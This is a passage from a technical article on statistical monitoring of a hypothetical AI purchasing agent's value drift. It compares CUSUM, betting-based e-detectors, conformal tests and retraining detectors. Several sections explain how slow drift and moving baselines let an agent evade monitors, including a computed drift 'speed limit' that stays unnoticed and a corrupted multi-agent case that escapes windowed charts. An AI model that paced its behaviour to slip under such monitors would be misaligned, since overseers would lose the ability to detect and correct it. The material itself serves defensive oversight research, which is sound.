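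The table compares the three settings. The figures for slopes with noise come from treating the total as a random walk whose average step increases each day. The last three rows use Siegmund's approximation.

| | k = 0.5, h = 5 | k = 0.25, h = 8.46 | k = 0.1, h = 14.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.02 points a day, ignoring noise | 82 days | 66 days | 64 days |
| Same drift, with noise | about 58 days | about 53 days | about 57 days |
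| Drift of 0.002 points a day, with noise | about 230 days | about 200 days | about 190 days |
| Rise to 20.4% that then stays there | about 200 days | about 130 days | about 110 days |
| Sudden jump to 24% | about 4 days | about 5 days | about 8 days |
| Time between false alarms if the recorded baseline is 0.37 points too low | about 220 days | about 150 days | about 120 days |

All three detect the purchasing agent's drift much sooner than a Shewhart chart, which takes about 98 days at the same false-alarm interval. By day 98 the agent has put price first roughly 380 more times than it would have without the drift, compared with 130 by day 57.

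A small allowance is clearly better when the drift is slower still, or when it stops early. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, analysed changes that eventually settle at a fixed level. The CUSUM's delay grows in proportion to the threshold if that level is above the allowance, but exponentially if it is below, because the total then tends to fall and only chance variation can push it over the threshold. A rise to 20.4%, or 0.2 standard deviations, is below the allowance when k is 0.5.

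A small allowance slows the detection of sudden jumps. After a faulty model upgrade takes the rate to 24%, the chart with k = 0.1 needs about twice as long to detect the change as the one with k = 0.5. The company can avoid most of this delay by running a Shewhart chart alongside, but that adds some false alarms.

Errors in the baseline are a more serious problem. If the company estimates the 20% from 30 days of work, the estimate has a standard error of 0.37 points. A baseline that is too low by this amount has the same effect on the chart as a small permanent rise. With k = 0.1, the error is larger than the allowance, and the mean time between false alarms falls from 940 days to about 120. A small allowance therefore makes sense only with a long or otherwise precise baseline. For this agent, k = 0.25 is probably the best single choice.

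### Tests built for a moving change

Statisticians in industrial quality control have studied linear drift for decades. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts on a mean that drifts linearly. F. F. Gan published a paper on CUSUM charts under linear drift in 1992 and another on how long such charts run before they signal, *Average Run Lengths for Cumulative Sum Control Charts Under Linear Trend* (1996). This work is easy to miss from outside the field, and *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) reports finding no earlier work on detecting gradual change as it happens. The 2022 paper still makes the useful argument that a method that looks for a single new state after the change may react late to a gradual change, or not at all.

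A test designed for slopes seems a natural choice for slow drift, and *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) examined how much this helps by comparing five charts on linear drifts. The GLR chart for linear trends performed best overall when false alarms were very rare. At more practical false-alarm rates, a generalised form of the EWMA also gave balanced protection against drifts of different sizes.

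Han and Tsung proved that, as false alarms become very rare, the GLR beats the CUSUM on any lasting change except the size for which the CUSUM was designed. But in their simulations, which averaged about 870 observations between false alarms, the CUSUM detected a change that settled at an eighth of a standard deviation sooner than the GLR did. It took 322 observations on average, while the two versions of the GLR took 371 and 377. A company that accepts a false alarm every two or three years is in this range, so it should compare charts by simulation before adopting a complicated one.

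Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, supply the general theory for changes that keep moving. Lorden's rule assumes that every observation after the change provides the same amount of evidence. On a slope, the amount grows from day to day. After n days the expected total is

g(n) = Σ (bi)² / 2 ≈ b²n³ / 6,

where i runs over the days since the drift began. They prove that, as false alarms become very rare, no test can have a worst-case mean delay much shorter than the time at which g(n) reaches the logarithm of the average run length. For a slope, this gives

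delay ≈ (6 log(average run length) / b²)<sup>1/3</sup>.

The evidence of drift grows with the cube of time as long as the drift continues and the baseline stays fixed. Halving the speed of the drift therefore makes detection take only about 1.6 times as long, while halving the size of a lasting jump makes it take four times as long.

The formula estimates the number of days poorly here. At an average run length of 940, it gives 74 days, which is longer than the ordinary CUSUM needs. The formula applies in the limit where false alarms are rare, and they are again not rare enough.

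A CUSUM built for a known slope also loses the one-line update. The evidence from today's rate depends on when the drift is assumed to have started, so the company has to recalculate the total for every possible starting day. New data can even move the best estimate of the starting day earlier. Liang and colleagues give a three-day example with exponential growth. After observations of 1 and 0, the best estimate is the second day, but a third observation of 10 moves it to the first.

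To limit computation, they consider only recent days as possible starting points for the drift. They show that this doesn't reduce performance asymptotically if the window is longer than the expected detection delay. When the slope is unknown, they estimate it along with the starting day. In their simulations, this reduced performance only slightly if the window was long enough. For the purchasing agent, the window would have to cover several months.

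They tried the method on Covid cases in three American counties, starting on 15 June 2021, when case numbers were roughly flat. In all three, the statistic rose clearly above its threshold around late July and stayed there. A new wave is much easier to detect than the purchasing agent's drift, because cases grow exponentially at first.

If a change fades so that the evidence per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the change, the total evidence grows too slowly for the theory's guarantee to hold. The evidence could shrink this way if the agent returned to its old habits, or if the company kept moving the reference value towards the agent's recent behaviour.

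*Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (Brucks, Banerjee and Mishra, 2023) develops a similar test for space debris approaching a satellite, where the signal also keeps growing. The paper shows that setting the threshold to the logarithm of the desired average time between false alarms guarantees an average at least that long. Its proof that the test is optimal requires the average evidence per observation to settle at a finite value, which rules out drift that rises in a straight line forever. The purchasing agent's drift would have to level off eventually because its rate cannot exceed 100%, but that would happen far too late for the optimality result to help.

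### When one day's choices affect the next

The false-alarm figures so far assume that each day is independent of the one before, which is doubtful for an agent that carries notes from day to day. *DriftGuard* (2026) offers a way to measure the influence of such notes by comparing paired runs of an agent. The comparison tests whether a stored memory changes the next action, such as which tool the agent calls and with what settings, and whether that change affects security or task completion.

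Suppose the correlation between one day's rate and the next is r, and that it dies away in the simplest way, with a correlation of r² two days apart, r³ three days apart, and so on. Over a long period, the variance of the summed z values is then larger than it would be for independent days by a factor of

(1 + r) / (1 − r).

A correlation of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 1.5, a correlation of 0.5 by 3, and a correlation of 0.9 by 19. High days come in clusters, which make a CUSUM rise.

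Bourazas gives an example with k = 0.5 and a threshold that should produce a false alarm every 200 observations. It produces one every 38 when successive observations have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of −0.5, where high and low values tend to alternate, the interval grows to 743 and the chart reacts too slowly. For the purchasing agent with k = 0.1 and h = 14.5, even a correlation of 0.2 would cut the interval from 940 days to roughly 400. Thirty days of data cannot rule out a correlation of that size, because the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.18.

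Decisions on the same day can also be correlated. If the average correlation between any two of the 400 decisions is only 0.005, the variance of the daily rate triples and its standard deviation rises from 2 points to 3.5. The company should therefore calculate the standard deviation from the day-to-day scatter in the baseline period, not from the formula for independent decisions.

The simplest remedy for correlation between days is to multiply the standard deviation used for scaling by the square root of the factor above. At r = 0.2 this reduces the purchasing agent's slope from 0.01 to 0.008 standard deviations a day. Ignoring noise, the chart with k = 0.1 then takes 72 days to signal instead of 64. The company can also chart weekly averages, which are usually less correlated than daily ones, but it then has to wait until the end of the week.

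The standard remedy, according to Bourazas, is to predict each day's value from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors, which in the simplest case are z<sub>t</sub> − r z<sub>t−1</sub>. If the prediction model is right, these errors are independent and the usual thresholds apply again. But Han and Tsung point out that a constant shift in the original data becomes a changing one in the errors. With r = 0.5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation appears in full on the first day and at half its size afterwards, because the prediction then includes the other half. The remaining half equals 0.58 standard deviations of the errors, the same as the shift after dividing by the larger standard deviation, so neither remedy recovers the information lost to the correlation.

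Another approach builds the correlation into the likelihood ratio. This requires a correct model of how each day depends on the last, which is harder to get for an AI agent than for a machine tool. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) tested charts of this kind on simulated data. The CUSUM beat the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in every case tested, though its advantage usually shrank as the correlation grew stronger.

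Paired replay removes most of the correlation caused by outside events, such as a supplier's week-long discount, but not the correlation caused by the current agent's own notes.

When an agent learns from its own history, a very high correlation should not be treated simply as noise. If drift reinforces itself, as Arike and colleagues' results suggest it may, and nothing corrects it, r is close to 1 and the rate can wander far without any outside cause. A rate that wanders from 20% to 27% and stays there for months is still value drift, but dividing by a much larger standard deviation would stop the test from raising an alarm. The company should estimate the correlation during a period when it has independently checked the agent's choices, and investigate if the correlation later rises.

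## Tests that need no model of the data

The false-alarm figures for a CUSUM depend on assumptions about the data, such as normally distributed daily rates with a known scatter. An agent's choices rarely fit these assumptions for long, because discounts, new product lines and the agent's own notes change how its daily rate varies.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

The company might instead run an ordinary significance test every morning to check whether the agent's average rate since monitoring began differs from 20% at the 5% level. If the company runs this test only once, on an amount of data fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If it repeats the test daily as data accumulates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten days and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

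Li measured the effect on the language model judges discussed earlier. According to Li, the industry's default practice is to compare recent scores with a baseline after every new observation. This test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot ratings and 67% of unchanged streams of summary ratings. A test based on betting raised false alarms on 3% of the same streams.

### Betting against the baseline

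Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the purchasing agent puts price first more than 20% of the time. If the odds are fair for a rate of 20%, the gambler can't expect to make money unless the rate is higher, so a large profit is evidence of a change. Statisticians call the payoff an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed.

For a signal x<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1 and a tolerated mean m, each observation multiplies the gambler's money by

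L<sub>t</sub> = 1 + c(x<sub>t</sub> − m),

where c sets the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 1/m, so that the money never becomes negative. For the purchasing agent, x<sub>t</sub> is 1 if it puts price first and 0 if it puts safety first. With m = 0.20 and c = 0.3125, a price-first choice multiplies the money by 1.25 and a safety-first choice by 0.9375. At a rate of 20% the average multiplier is exactly 1:

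0.20 × 1.25 + 0.80 × 0.9375 = 1.

At a rate of 25%, each decision multiplies the money by about 1.016 on average, and the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.0074 per decision. This growth in the logarithm equals the divergence calculated earlier for a rise from 20% to 25%, and no other value of c makes the logarithm grow faster on average at a rate of 25%.

A gambler who started long before the change may have lost most of the money by the time it comes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new one-unit bet at every observation. An e-detector combines these bets into one running figure, either by adding them up or by keeping only the most successful:

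M<sub>t</sub> = (M<sub>t−1</sub> + 1) L<sub>t</sub> (sum)

M<sub>t</sub> = max(M<sub>t−1</sub>, 1) L<sub>t</sub> (maximum)

Both start from zero. The sum generalises the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and the maximum generalises the CUSUM. Here are six invented decisions:

| Decision | Choice | L | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | 0.9375 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Safety | 0.9375 | 1.82 | 0.94 |
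| 3 | Price | 1.25 | 3.52 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Safety | 0.9375 | 4.24 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Price | 1.25 | 6.55 | 1.46 |
| 6 | Price | 1.25 | 9.43 | 1.83 |

If the company raises an alarm when M<sub>t</sub> reaches 1/a, the average run length is at least 1/a when nothing has changed. This is because each decision adds 1 to the sum and then multiplies it by a number that averages at most 1, so the sum grows by at most 1 per decision on average. Its mean value at the alarm therefore cannot exceed the mean number of decisions before the alarm. The sum is at least 1/a at that point, so the mean number of decisions is too. The maximum is never larger than the sum, so the guarantee also holds when the alarm uses the maximum.

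The company sets the threshold at 10,000 for an average run length of 10,000 decisions, or 25 days. If the agent's rate then jumps to 25%, the sum takes about 500 decisions to reach the threshold from zero. A CUSUM with an exactly calculated threshold takes about 450, so skipping that calculation adds little delay. Raising the threshold to 376,000 guarantees an average of at least 940 days between false alarms and only roughly doubles the detection time, to about 1,000 decisions.

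The maximum does much worse with the same threshold of 10,000. It takes about 1,100 decisions to detect the jump, and its false alarms come roughly ten years apart. The company could lower the threshold, but it would need a model of the data to calculate the right one. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when no such model is available.

They demonstrated the difference on eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team whose form varied too much for a simple statistical model. They tested for an improvement in the team's average points margin and required an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The sum raised an alarm in March 2015, during the star player LeBron James's first season back, and the maximum raised one eleven months later.

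### Choosing the size of the bet

The best c depends on the size of the change, much as the allowance k does in a CUSUM. With c = 0.3125, the gambler's money tends to shrink until the agent's rate passes 22.4%, which takes about 120 days of slow drift. With c = 0.0625, the best choice for a rate of 21%, the money tends to grow once the agent's rate passes 20.5%, which takes 25 days.

The company can run several e-detectors with different values of c and average them, which keeps the guarantee, whereas picking the largest at each moment would lose it. Shin and colleagues used 69 bet sizes to follow the Cavaliers' wins and losses. In a simulated rise from 50% to 60%, the worst mean delay of their averaged sum fell between 91 observations, for a CUSUM designed for exactly this change, and 124, for a generalised likelihood ratio test. Both of those tests used thresholds set by simulation, which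 the averaged sum did not need.

Betting on each decision works better than betting on each day's average. Because c cannot exceed 1/m, which is 5 here, one bet on a daily rate of 25% multiplies the money by at most 1.25. Four hundred separate bets on decisions at the same rate typically multiply it by about 19. The test assumes only that the signal lies between 0 and 1, so it can't exploit the much lower variance of daily averages.

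### Setting a tolerance

The guarantee on false alarms requires that, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of the next observation is at most m. Decisions don't have to be independent, and the rate can change over time. The company can therefore set m to the highest rate it will accept. With m = 0.22, the guarantee holds even if the agent's rate varies for any reason, as long as it stays at or below 22%.

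If the rate stays at 20%, false alarms are much rarer than the guarantee requires. With m = 0.22, a threshold of 10,000 and the best c for detecting 25%, they come more than five years apart on average. But a jump to 25% takes about 1,100 decisions to detect instead of 500, and slow drift produces no evidence on average for its first 100 days. By then, the agent has put price first about 400 more times than it would have without the drift.

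The condition must hold for every decision, not just on average over the long run. During a supplier's discount, the chance that the agent puts price first may be 40% for a whole morning. That breaks the condition even if the rate over the year is exactly 20%, and false alarms can then come more often than once every 1/a decisions. A steel shortage breaks it for longer. The company could raise the tolerance m to 40% to cover such periods, but that would hide any plausible drift.

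Paired replay avoids much of this problem. The company sets x to 1 if only the current agent puts price first on an order, to 0 if only the frozen copy does, and to 0.5 if they make the same choice. With m = 0.5, the condition holds as long as the current agent is no more likely than the frozen copy to put price first on any order. Discounts and shortages affect both versions, so they don't violate the condition.

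Even when the condition holds, an average run length of 10,000 decisions allows some false alarms to come much earlier. The company can instead limit the probability of ever having a false alarm. Shin and colleagues do this by giving each new bet a smaller starting stake, so that the stakes never total more than one unit. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so drift that begins in an agent's third year takes longer to detect than drift that begins in its first month.

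### Bets that learn what to look for

So far the company has had to decide in advance which behaviour to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bettor that uses the data to choose what to measure. Before each new text arrives, the bettor uses earlier texts to propose a feature that may have become more common. The payoff is the feature's value in the new text minus its average in a fixed calibration set collected before monitoring began. Even if the bettor keeps switching features, it can't expect to profit when nothing has changed, provided it never uses the calibration set to choose its bets.

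In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the reviews and soon found one that captured the change. This method detected the change faster than a monitor that compared each review with a prewritten description of ambiance. The team also monitored software that drafts clinical notes at a San Francisco hospital, before and after a known model update. The drafts became more concise after the update, and clinicians less often had to remove redundant material.

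A monitor like this could reveal that the purchasing agent has begun to justify its choices by delivery speed, which nobody had thought to measure. But these experiments covered large, sudden changes, and the method assumes independent observations. Its guarantee is also approximate and improves as the calibration set grows. Thirty items were enough in the experiments, but a rate of 20% estimated from thirty purchasing decisions has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Detecting slow drift requires a calibration set of many thousands.

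### Audits that can stop at any time

Betting also suits a human audit, in which reviewers choose each case after seeing the last and stop when they have seen enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does, and its limit on false conclusions holds whenever the audit stops.

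Suppose the company requires the agent's exceptions to the safety rule to be justified, in reviewers' judgment, at least 90% of the time in every major product category. The auditors suspect a problem with brake parts and bet that the true figure there is 60%. Each unjustified exception multiplies their money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each justified one by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If they report a failure only once their money reaches 20 times their original stake, the chance of a false report is at most 5%. If the true figure is 60%, they need about a dozen cases on average to reach that threshold. They can also switch to another category at any point and carry their money over.

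Finding no failure proves less, because the auditors may have looked in the wrong place. The method therefore also tests the claim that the auditors' strategy will lead them to a failing category within a set number of cases. If the test rejects this claim, the system has passed this particular audit. The paper proves that no valid test can reliably reject the claim before the auditors reach the set number of cases. It also proves that a pass shows the whole system to be sound only if the auditors would eventually find any failure that exists.

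In the experiments, detecting failures depended heavily on which cases the auditors chose. When a simulated system gave degraded answers to chemistry questions, auditors who knew where the failures were often needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect them, while auditors who sampled evenly from every subject frequently passed the system. On a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes, accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and an adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst ones.

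The method assumes that the system stays the same during the audit, so auditors monitoring drift should work on a frozen copy of the agent or on its past decisions. The 5% limit applies to each audit separately, so twelve independent monthly audits of a healthy agent could produce at least one false report in up to 46% of years.

### Testing whether order matters

All these tests need either a stated rate or a calibration set, but conformal test martingales, the type of test that WATCH adapts, do not. They test whether the order of the data matters. If the agent has not changed and its decisions don't influence one another, its record should be in random order, with price-first choices no more common late in the record than early.

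Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe how this works:

1. Give each observation a score for how unusual it is.
2. Rank the newest score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random, and express the rank as a number p between 0 and 1.
3. Bet that p will be high, or that it will be low. A simple bet multiplies the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to 1 for high values and −1 for low ones.

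If order doesn't matter, every value of p is equally likely and the bets make no money on average. Vovk and colleagues tested the method on a stream of white wines followed by red ones. They scored each wine by the error a program made when predicting the wine's quality from its chemistry. The gambler's money grew to around 10<sup>70</sup> times the stake. With the same betting procedure, the median delay in detecting the change ranged from 51 wines to 562, depending on the prediction program and on whether the score kept the direction of the error.

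In some runs the money stopped growing partway through the red wines, which had become what Vovk and colleagues call "a new normal". This happens because each new observation joins the record against which the method ranks later ones. Suppose the purchasing agent puts price first in 20% of decisions for 30 days and in 25% from then on:

| Time since the change | Price-first rate in the whole record | Evidence per decision |
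|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.0074 |
| 30 days | 22.5% | 0.0017 |
| 120 days | 24% | 0.0003 |

The evidence from each decision shrinks so fast that the total has a limit, roughly what 30 days of decisions would provide against a fixed baseline of 20%. That is more than enough for an alarm here. But if monitoring had begun only one day before the change, even the best bettor's money would typically level off at less than 20 times its starting amount, short of the usual alarm threshold of 100 times. A conformal test therefore needs a long record from before the drift, and the company has to act on the alarm when it comes, because the evidence does not keep growing afterwards.

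Slow drift keeps producing evidence as long as the rate keeps rising, though less than it would against a fixed baseline. In a 2026 demonstration, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* applies the method to a gradual change in which the share of anomalies rises from 0% to 100% over 1,000 observations. The purchasing agent makes 1,000 decisions in two and a half days, so the drift the company has to detect is far slower.

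Harmless patterns in the sequence, such as a seasonal shortage or a run of similar orders, can also make the bets profitable, and there is no m to raise as a tolerance. Conversely, *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that leaves every value of p equally likely, so no test of this kind can detect it. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a conformal test that raises no alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

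### Detectors built for retraining

Machine-learning engineers have their own tests for concept drift, a change in the relationship a predictor has learned. Three are common in software libraries, and the company could apply each to the agent by coding price-first choices as 1 and safety-first choices as 0.

**DDM**, the Drift Detection Method, tracks a predictor's error rate. After t predictions it calculates the share of errors so far, p<sub>t</sub>, and its standard error, s<sub>t</sub> = √(p<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)/t). It stores p<sub>t</sub> and s<sub>t</sub> from the point where their sum was lowest as p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub>. It gives a warning when p<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>t</sub> reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub> and declares drift at p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>. Engineers then train a new predictor on the data collected since the warning, and the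 counts start again.

DDM reacts slowly to gradual change because p<sub>t</sub> averages over everything since the last restart. If we ignore noise and the purchasing agent's slow drift begins after 30 stable days, DDM declares it after about 100 days. DDM also checks at every observation without correcting for the number of checks, so it has no guaranteed average run length.

**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent observations and considers ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. It declares a change if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

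√( ln(4n/δ) / 2h ), where 1/h = 1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>.

Here n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. ADWIN then drops the oldest data until no split shows such a difference. The window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change.

When the drift is steady, ADWIN's window grows until its two halves differ enough to trigger a cut, and then ADWIN drops the oldest data. With δ = 0.002 and a window that begins when the drift does, the purchasing agent's drift takes about 210 days to trigger the first cut, again ignoring noise. A refinement that uses the variance of the data shortens this to about 180 days. ADWIN keeps discarding old data as the drift continues, so the window soon contains none from the original 20% level.

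**Page-Hinkley** is a close relative of the CUSUM. It adds up the differences between each observation and the running mean, less a small allowance δ:

m<sub>t</sub> = Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄<sub>i</sub> − δ),

where x̄<sub>i</sub> is the mean of the first i observations. It raises an alarm when m<sub>t</sub> exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold. On a gradual change the running mean rises along with the behaviour, which makes the differences smaller. Li set the threshold using 60 unchanged streams, which kept false alarms low. But when a real update made the judge slightly more lenient, Page-Hinkley detected the change in only 8% of runs on chatbot ratings and 40% on summaries. The betting test detected it in 97% and 83%.

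Other methods treat gradual change as a transition between two stable states. Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, give the example of an insurer that introduces a new check for small claims and later extends it to large ones. Their method compares two neighbouring windows of cases to find sudden changes, then tests whether two of these mark the start and end of one gradual change. The purchasing agent might drift this way, one product category after another. If its drift had no clear start or end, the method might find no sudden changes.

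### Keeping the old data

DDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley are used to keep predictors accurate. If customers' habits have changed, last year's data makes a sales forecast worse, so it makes sense to discard the data and retrain. A company that monitors an agent's values needs to keep the old record, because it shows how the agent behaved when people reviewed and accepted it. An alarm is a reason to compare the agent with that record more closely.

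Suppose the agent's rate jumps from 20% to 25%, ADWIN detects the change, and a manager dismisses the alarm. ADWIN drops the data from before the jump, so its window contains only data at the 25% rate. If the rate later rises to 30%, the next alarm shows an increase of 5 points, although the agent is 10 points above the 20% rate that the company accepted.

The company can still use these detectors if it runs them on a copy of the data. It should store the averages before and after each declared change, keep the full record elsewhere, and check every alarm against the original 20%.

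## How a moving baseline absorbs drift

ADWIN at least signals a change before it drops old data. A company that compares its agent with a running average of the agent's recent behaviour can lose the original 20% without any alert.

### A gap that stops growing

Suppose the company updates its baseline every evening by moving it a fraction u of the way towards that day's rate:

M<sub>t</sub> = M<sub>t−1</sub> + u(z<sub>t</sub> − M<sub>t−1</sub>)

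M is the baseline and z is the day's price-first rate, both measured in standard deviations from the original 20%. The chart follows the gap between each day's rate and the previous evening's baseline. Every day the drift adds b to this gap, and the update removes a fraction u of it. The gap grows until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

gap = b / u.

The purchasing agent drifts by b = 0.01 standard deviations a day. With u = 0.05, the gap settles at 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 percentage points, and stays there as long as the drift continues. It reaches half that size in two weeks and 95% of it in two months.

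A CUSUM with an allowance of k = 0.5 subtracts more each day than the 0.2 that the difference adds on average, so its total does not tend to rise. Over a year, the agent moves 3.65 standard deviations. Its price-first rate reaches 27.3%, but the baseline reaches 26.9%, so the chart shows a difference much smaller than the ordinary daily scatter.

The chart will still raise occasional alarms by chance. Against a fixed baseline, a constant gap of 0.2 would trigger one about every 200 days. A moving baseline makes such alarms rarer, because it also rises during a chance run of high days. Whoever investigates an alarm will probably compare the agent with the current baseline, find a difference of 0.4 points and dismiss it.

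The baseline moves by u times the gap each day, so the gaps over any period add up to the baseline's movement divided by u. In the first year the baseline moves 3.45 standard deviations, so the gaps add up to 3.45 / 0.05 = 69. That would be far more than enough for an alarm at h = 5, but the allowance subtracts 0.5 a day, or about 183 over the year. The drift is now in the baseline, and the company could find it by comparing today's baseline with last year's, if it kept last year's.

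### How fast an agent can drift unnoticed

The gap stays below the allowance whenever

b < k × u.

An agent that drifts more slowly than this speed limit can go any distance without setting off an alarm, except by chance, because the test responds only to speed. With k = 0.5 and u = 0.05, the limit is 0.025 standard deviations a day, which is 0.05 percentage points a day or 18 points a year. The purchasing agent could go from 20% to 38% in a year without causing the chart to trend upward.

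A smaller allowance lowers the limit. With k = 0.25, the best single setting for this agent against a fixed baseline, the limit is still 9 points a year, so the chart misses the agent's drift of 7.3 points. With k = 0.1, the limit falls to 3.7 points a year, and the chart raises an alarm after about 180 days if we ignore noise. The same chart takes 64 days against a fixed baseline.

The company can also make the baseline slower. With u = 0.01, the gap settles at a full standard deviation, and the chart with k = 0.5 raises an alarm after about 118 days, compared with 82 for a fixed baseline. But a slow baseline also adjusts slowly to changes that a manager has approved. It takes ten weeks to absorb half of such a change, compared with two weeks for a baseline with u = 0.05, and the chart may keep raising alarms in the meantime.

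The table shows the limits of other kinds of reference. It assumes that drift starts on day one and continues at 0.02 points a day. The last column gives the fastest steady rise that a CUSUM with k = 0.5 does not tend to detect.

| What the company compares today's rate with | Gap after a year, in standard deviations | Fastest rise that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The original 20% | 3.65 | None |
| The mean of the whole record since day one | about 1.8 | None |
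| A 30-day window that ended 90 days ago | about 1.06 | 3.5 points a year |
| A moving baseline with u = 0.05 | 0.2 | 18 points a year |
| The previous 30 days | 0.155 | 24 points a year |

The gap for a window is the drift per day multiplied by the average age of the data in it. The previous 30 days are on average 15.5 days old, which gives a gap of 0.155. Moving the same window back by 90 days raises the average age to 105.5 days and makes the gap about seven times as large. For the first 90 days of drift, the window contains only sound behaviour, so the chart raises its alarm on about day 82, as it would with a fixed baseline. If the company misses the drift during that time, the window starts to fill with drifted behaviour. A rise that levels off after a month disappears from the chart about four months after levelling off.

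If the baseline is the mean of the whole record and behaviour drifts at a steady rate, the gap between them grows at half the speed of the drift. Ignoring noise, the alarm comes after about 145 days instead of 82. But this baseline also follows approved changes more and more slowly. After three years, a month of new behaviour makes up less than 3% of the record.

### Jumps that fade from the chart

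A moving baseline can absorb sudden changes too. Suppose a model upgrade takes the agent from 20% to 22% overnight, a rise of one standard deviation. Against a fixed baseline, the total of a CUSUM with k = 0.5 grows by 0.5 a day and passes the threshold of 5 in about ten days. With a moving baseline and u = 0.05, the gap between the agent and the baseline shrinks by 5% a day. After two weeks the gap is down to the allowance, k, and the total starts to fall from a peak of about 3.2. Unless random variation pushes the total over the threshold during those weeks, the chart never signals the change.

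*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves that this is a general property of windowed baselines. If a chart takes its limits from the last w observations, a lasting shift raises the probability of an alarm only during the first w observations after it. After that, the window contains only shifted data, and the probability returns to the false-alarm rate. Helm et al. point out that replacing the chart with a CUSUM does not help, because the problem is the reference, not the statistic. A CUSUM keeps whatever it accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but if the agent changes slowly enough, the CUSUM accumulates nothing.

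Their simulations also show why people use moving baselines. Five agents stored answers to 50 questions and kept asking one another for updates. The right answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. Helm and colleagues summarised the group's behaviour as a single number, using the map of answers that Bridgeford and Helm developed. A chart with fixed limits raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, while a chart based on the last 200 steps raised few.

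Then they corrupted one agent so that, from step 400, it began answering other agents with a meaningless phrase. The probability of it using the phrase rose to 75%, within 10 steps in one run and over 800 steps in another. The fast change set off several alarms in a row. During the slow change, the chart's limits rose along with the behaviour, and the behaviour stayed mostly within them. The slow change also did more lasting harm. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast change and partly recovered, but after the slow change it sank gradually and settled at a lower level. In 100 simplified repetitions without a language model, a chart with limits at five standard deviations responded to the slow change hardly more often than to no change.

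In the proof that such a change can always escape detection, the corrupted agent spreads a fixed number of bad answers over more and more windows. The total effect stays the same while the effect within any one window shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that normal behaviour is stable and that successive observations are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that neither is true even in their own simulations.

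Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary. They have not proved this, but it is hard to see how it could be false for a monitor that has only the behavioural record. An approved change and an unapproved one can produce identical numbers, and the record does not include which one was approved.

One practical response is to compare against both a moving and a fixed baseline. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on quantum encryption links, compares recent measurements with the 48 windows before them and with measurements from when the link was commissioned. An attack that builds up more slowly than the moving baseline adapts can evade the first comparison, but the second eventually detects it. However, harmless ageing of the equipment also accumulates in the fixed comparison, so its thresholds have to be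 higher.

A predictive model can also absorb drift, though people don't usually think of it as a baseline. Some detectors, such as DDM, track the errors of such a model. If the model keeps learning, it adapts to the change, and its errors fall again before a cumulative test has enough evidence to detect the drift. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) reports that a widely used type of self-updating classifier hides even strong drifts in this way at its default settings. Turning off the updating solves the problem but lowers accuracy by up to 24 percentage points after a complete change.

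### Updating only when there is no alarm

A common safeguard is to add new data to the baseline only if it has raised no alarm. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019) tested this safeguard in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*. They simulated 16 scenarios, with 100,000 control charts of each type per scenario, and designed every chart to give a false alarm about once in 370 samples. Each chart started with 5 or 200 good samples and then updated its limits until it had processed about 2,000.

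In most scenarios the process sometimes went wrong during the updating and stayed wrong until the chart raised an alarm. In half of the scenarios, the operator could then find the cause, trace when the trouble began and remove all the bad data from the baseline. In the other half the operator could not, so every bad sample that had slipped in before the alarm stayed there. After the updating, Huberts and colleagues measured how often each chart gave a false alarm on sound data:

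| Bad data during updating | Chart | Samples between false alarms, cause not found | Same, bad data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts, rare | Shewhart | 143 or 208 | 369 or 371 |
| | CUSUM | 189 or 226 | 344 |
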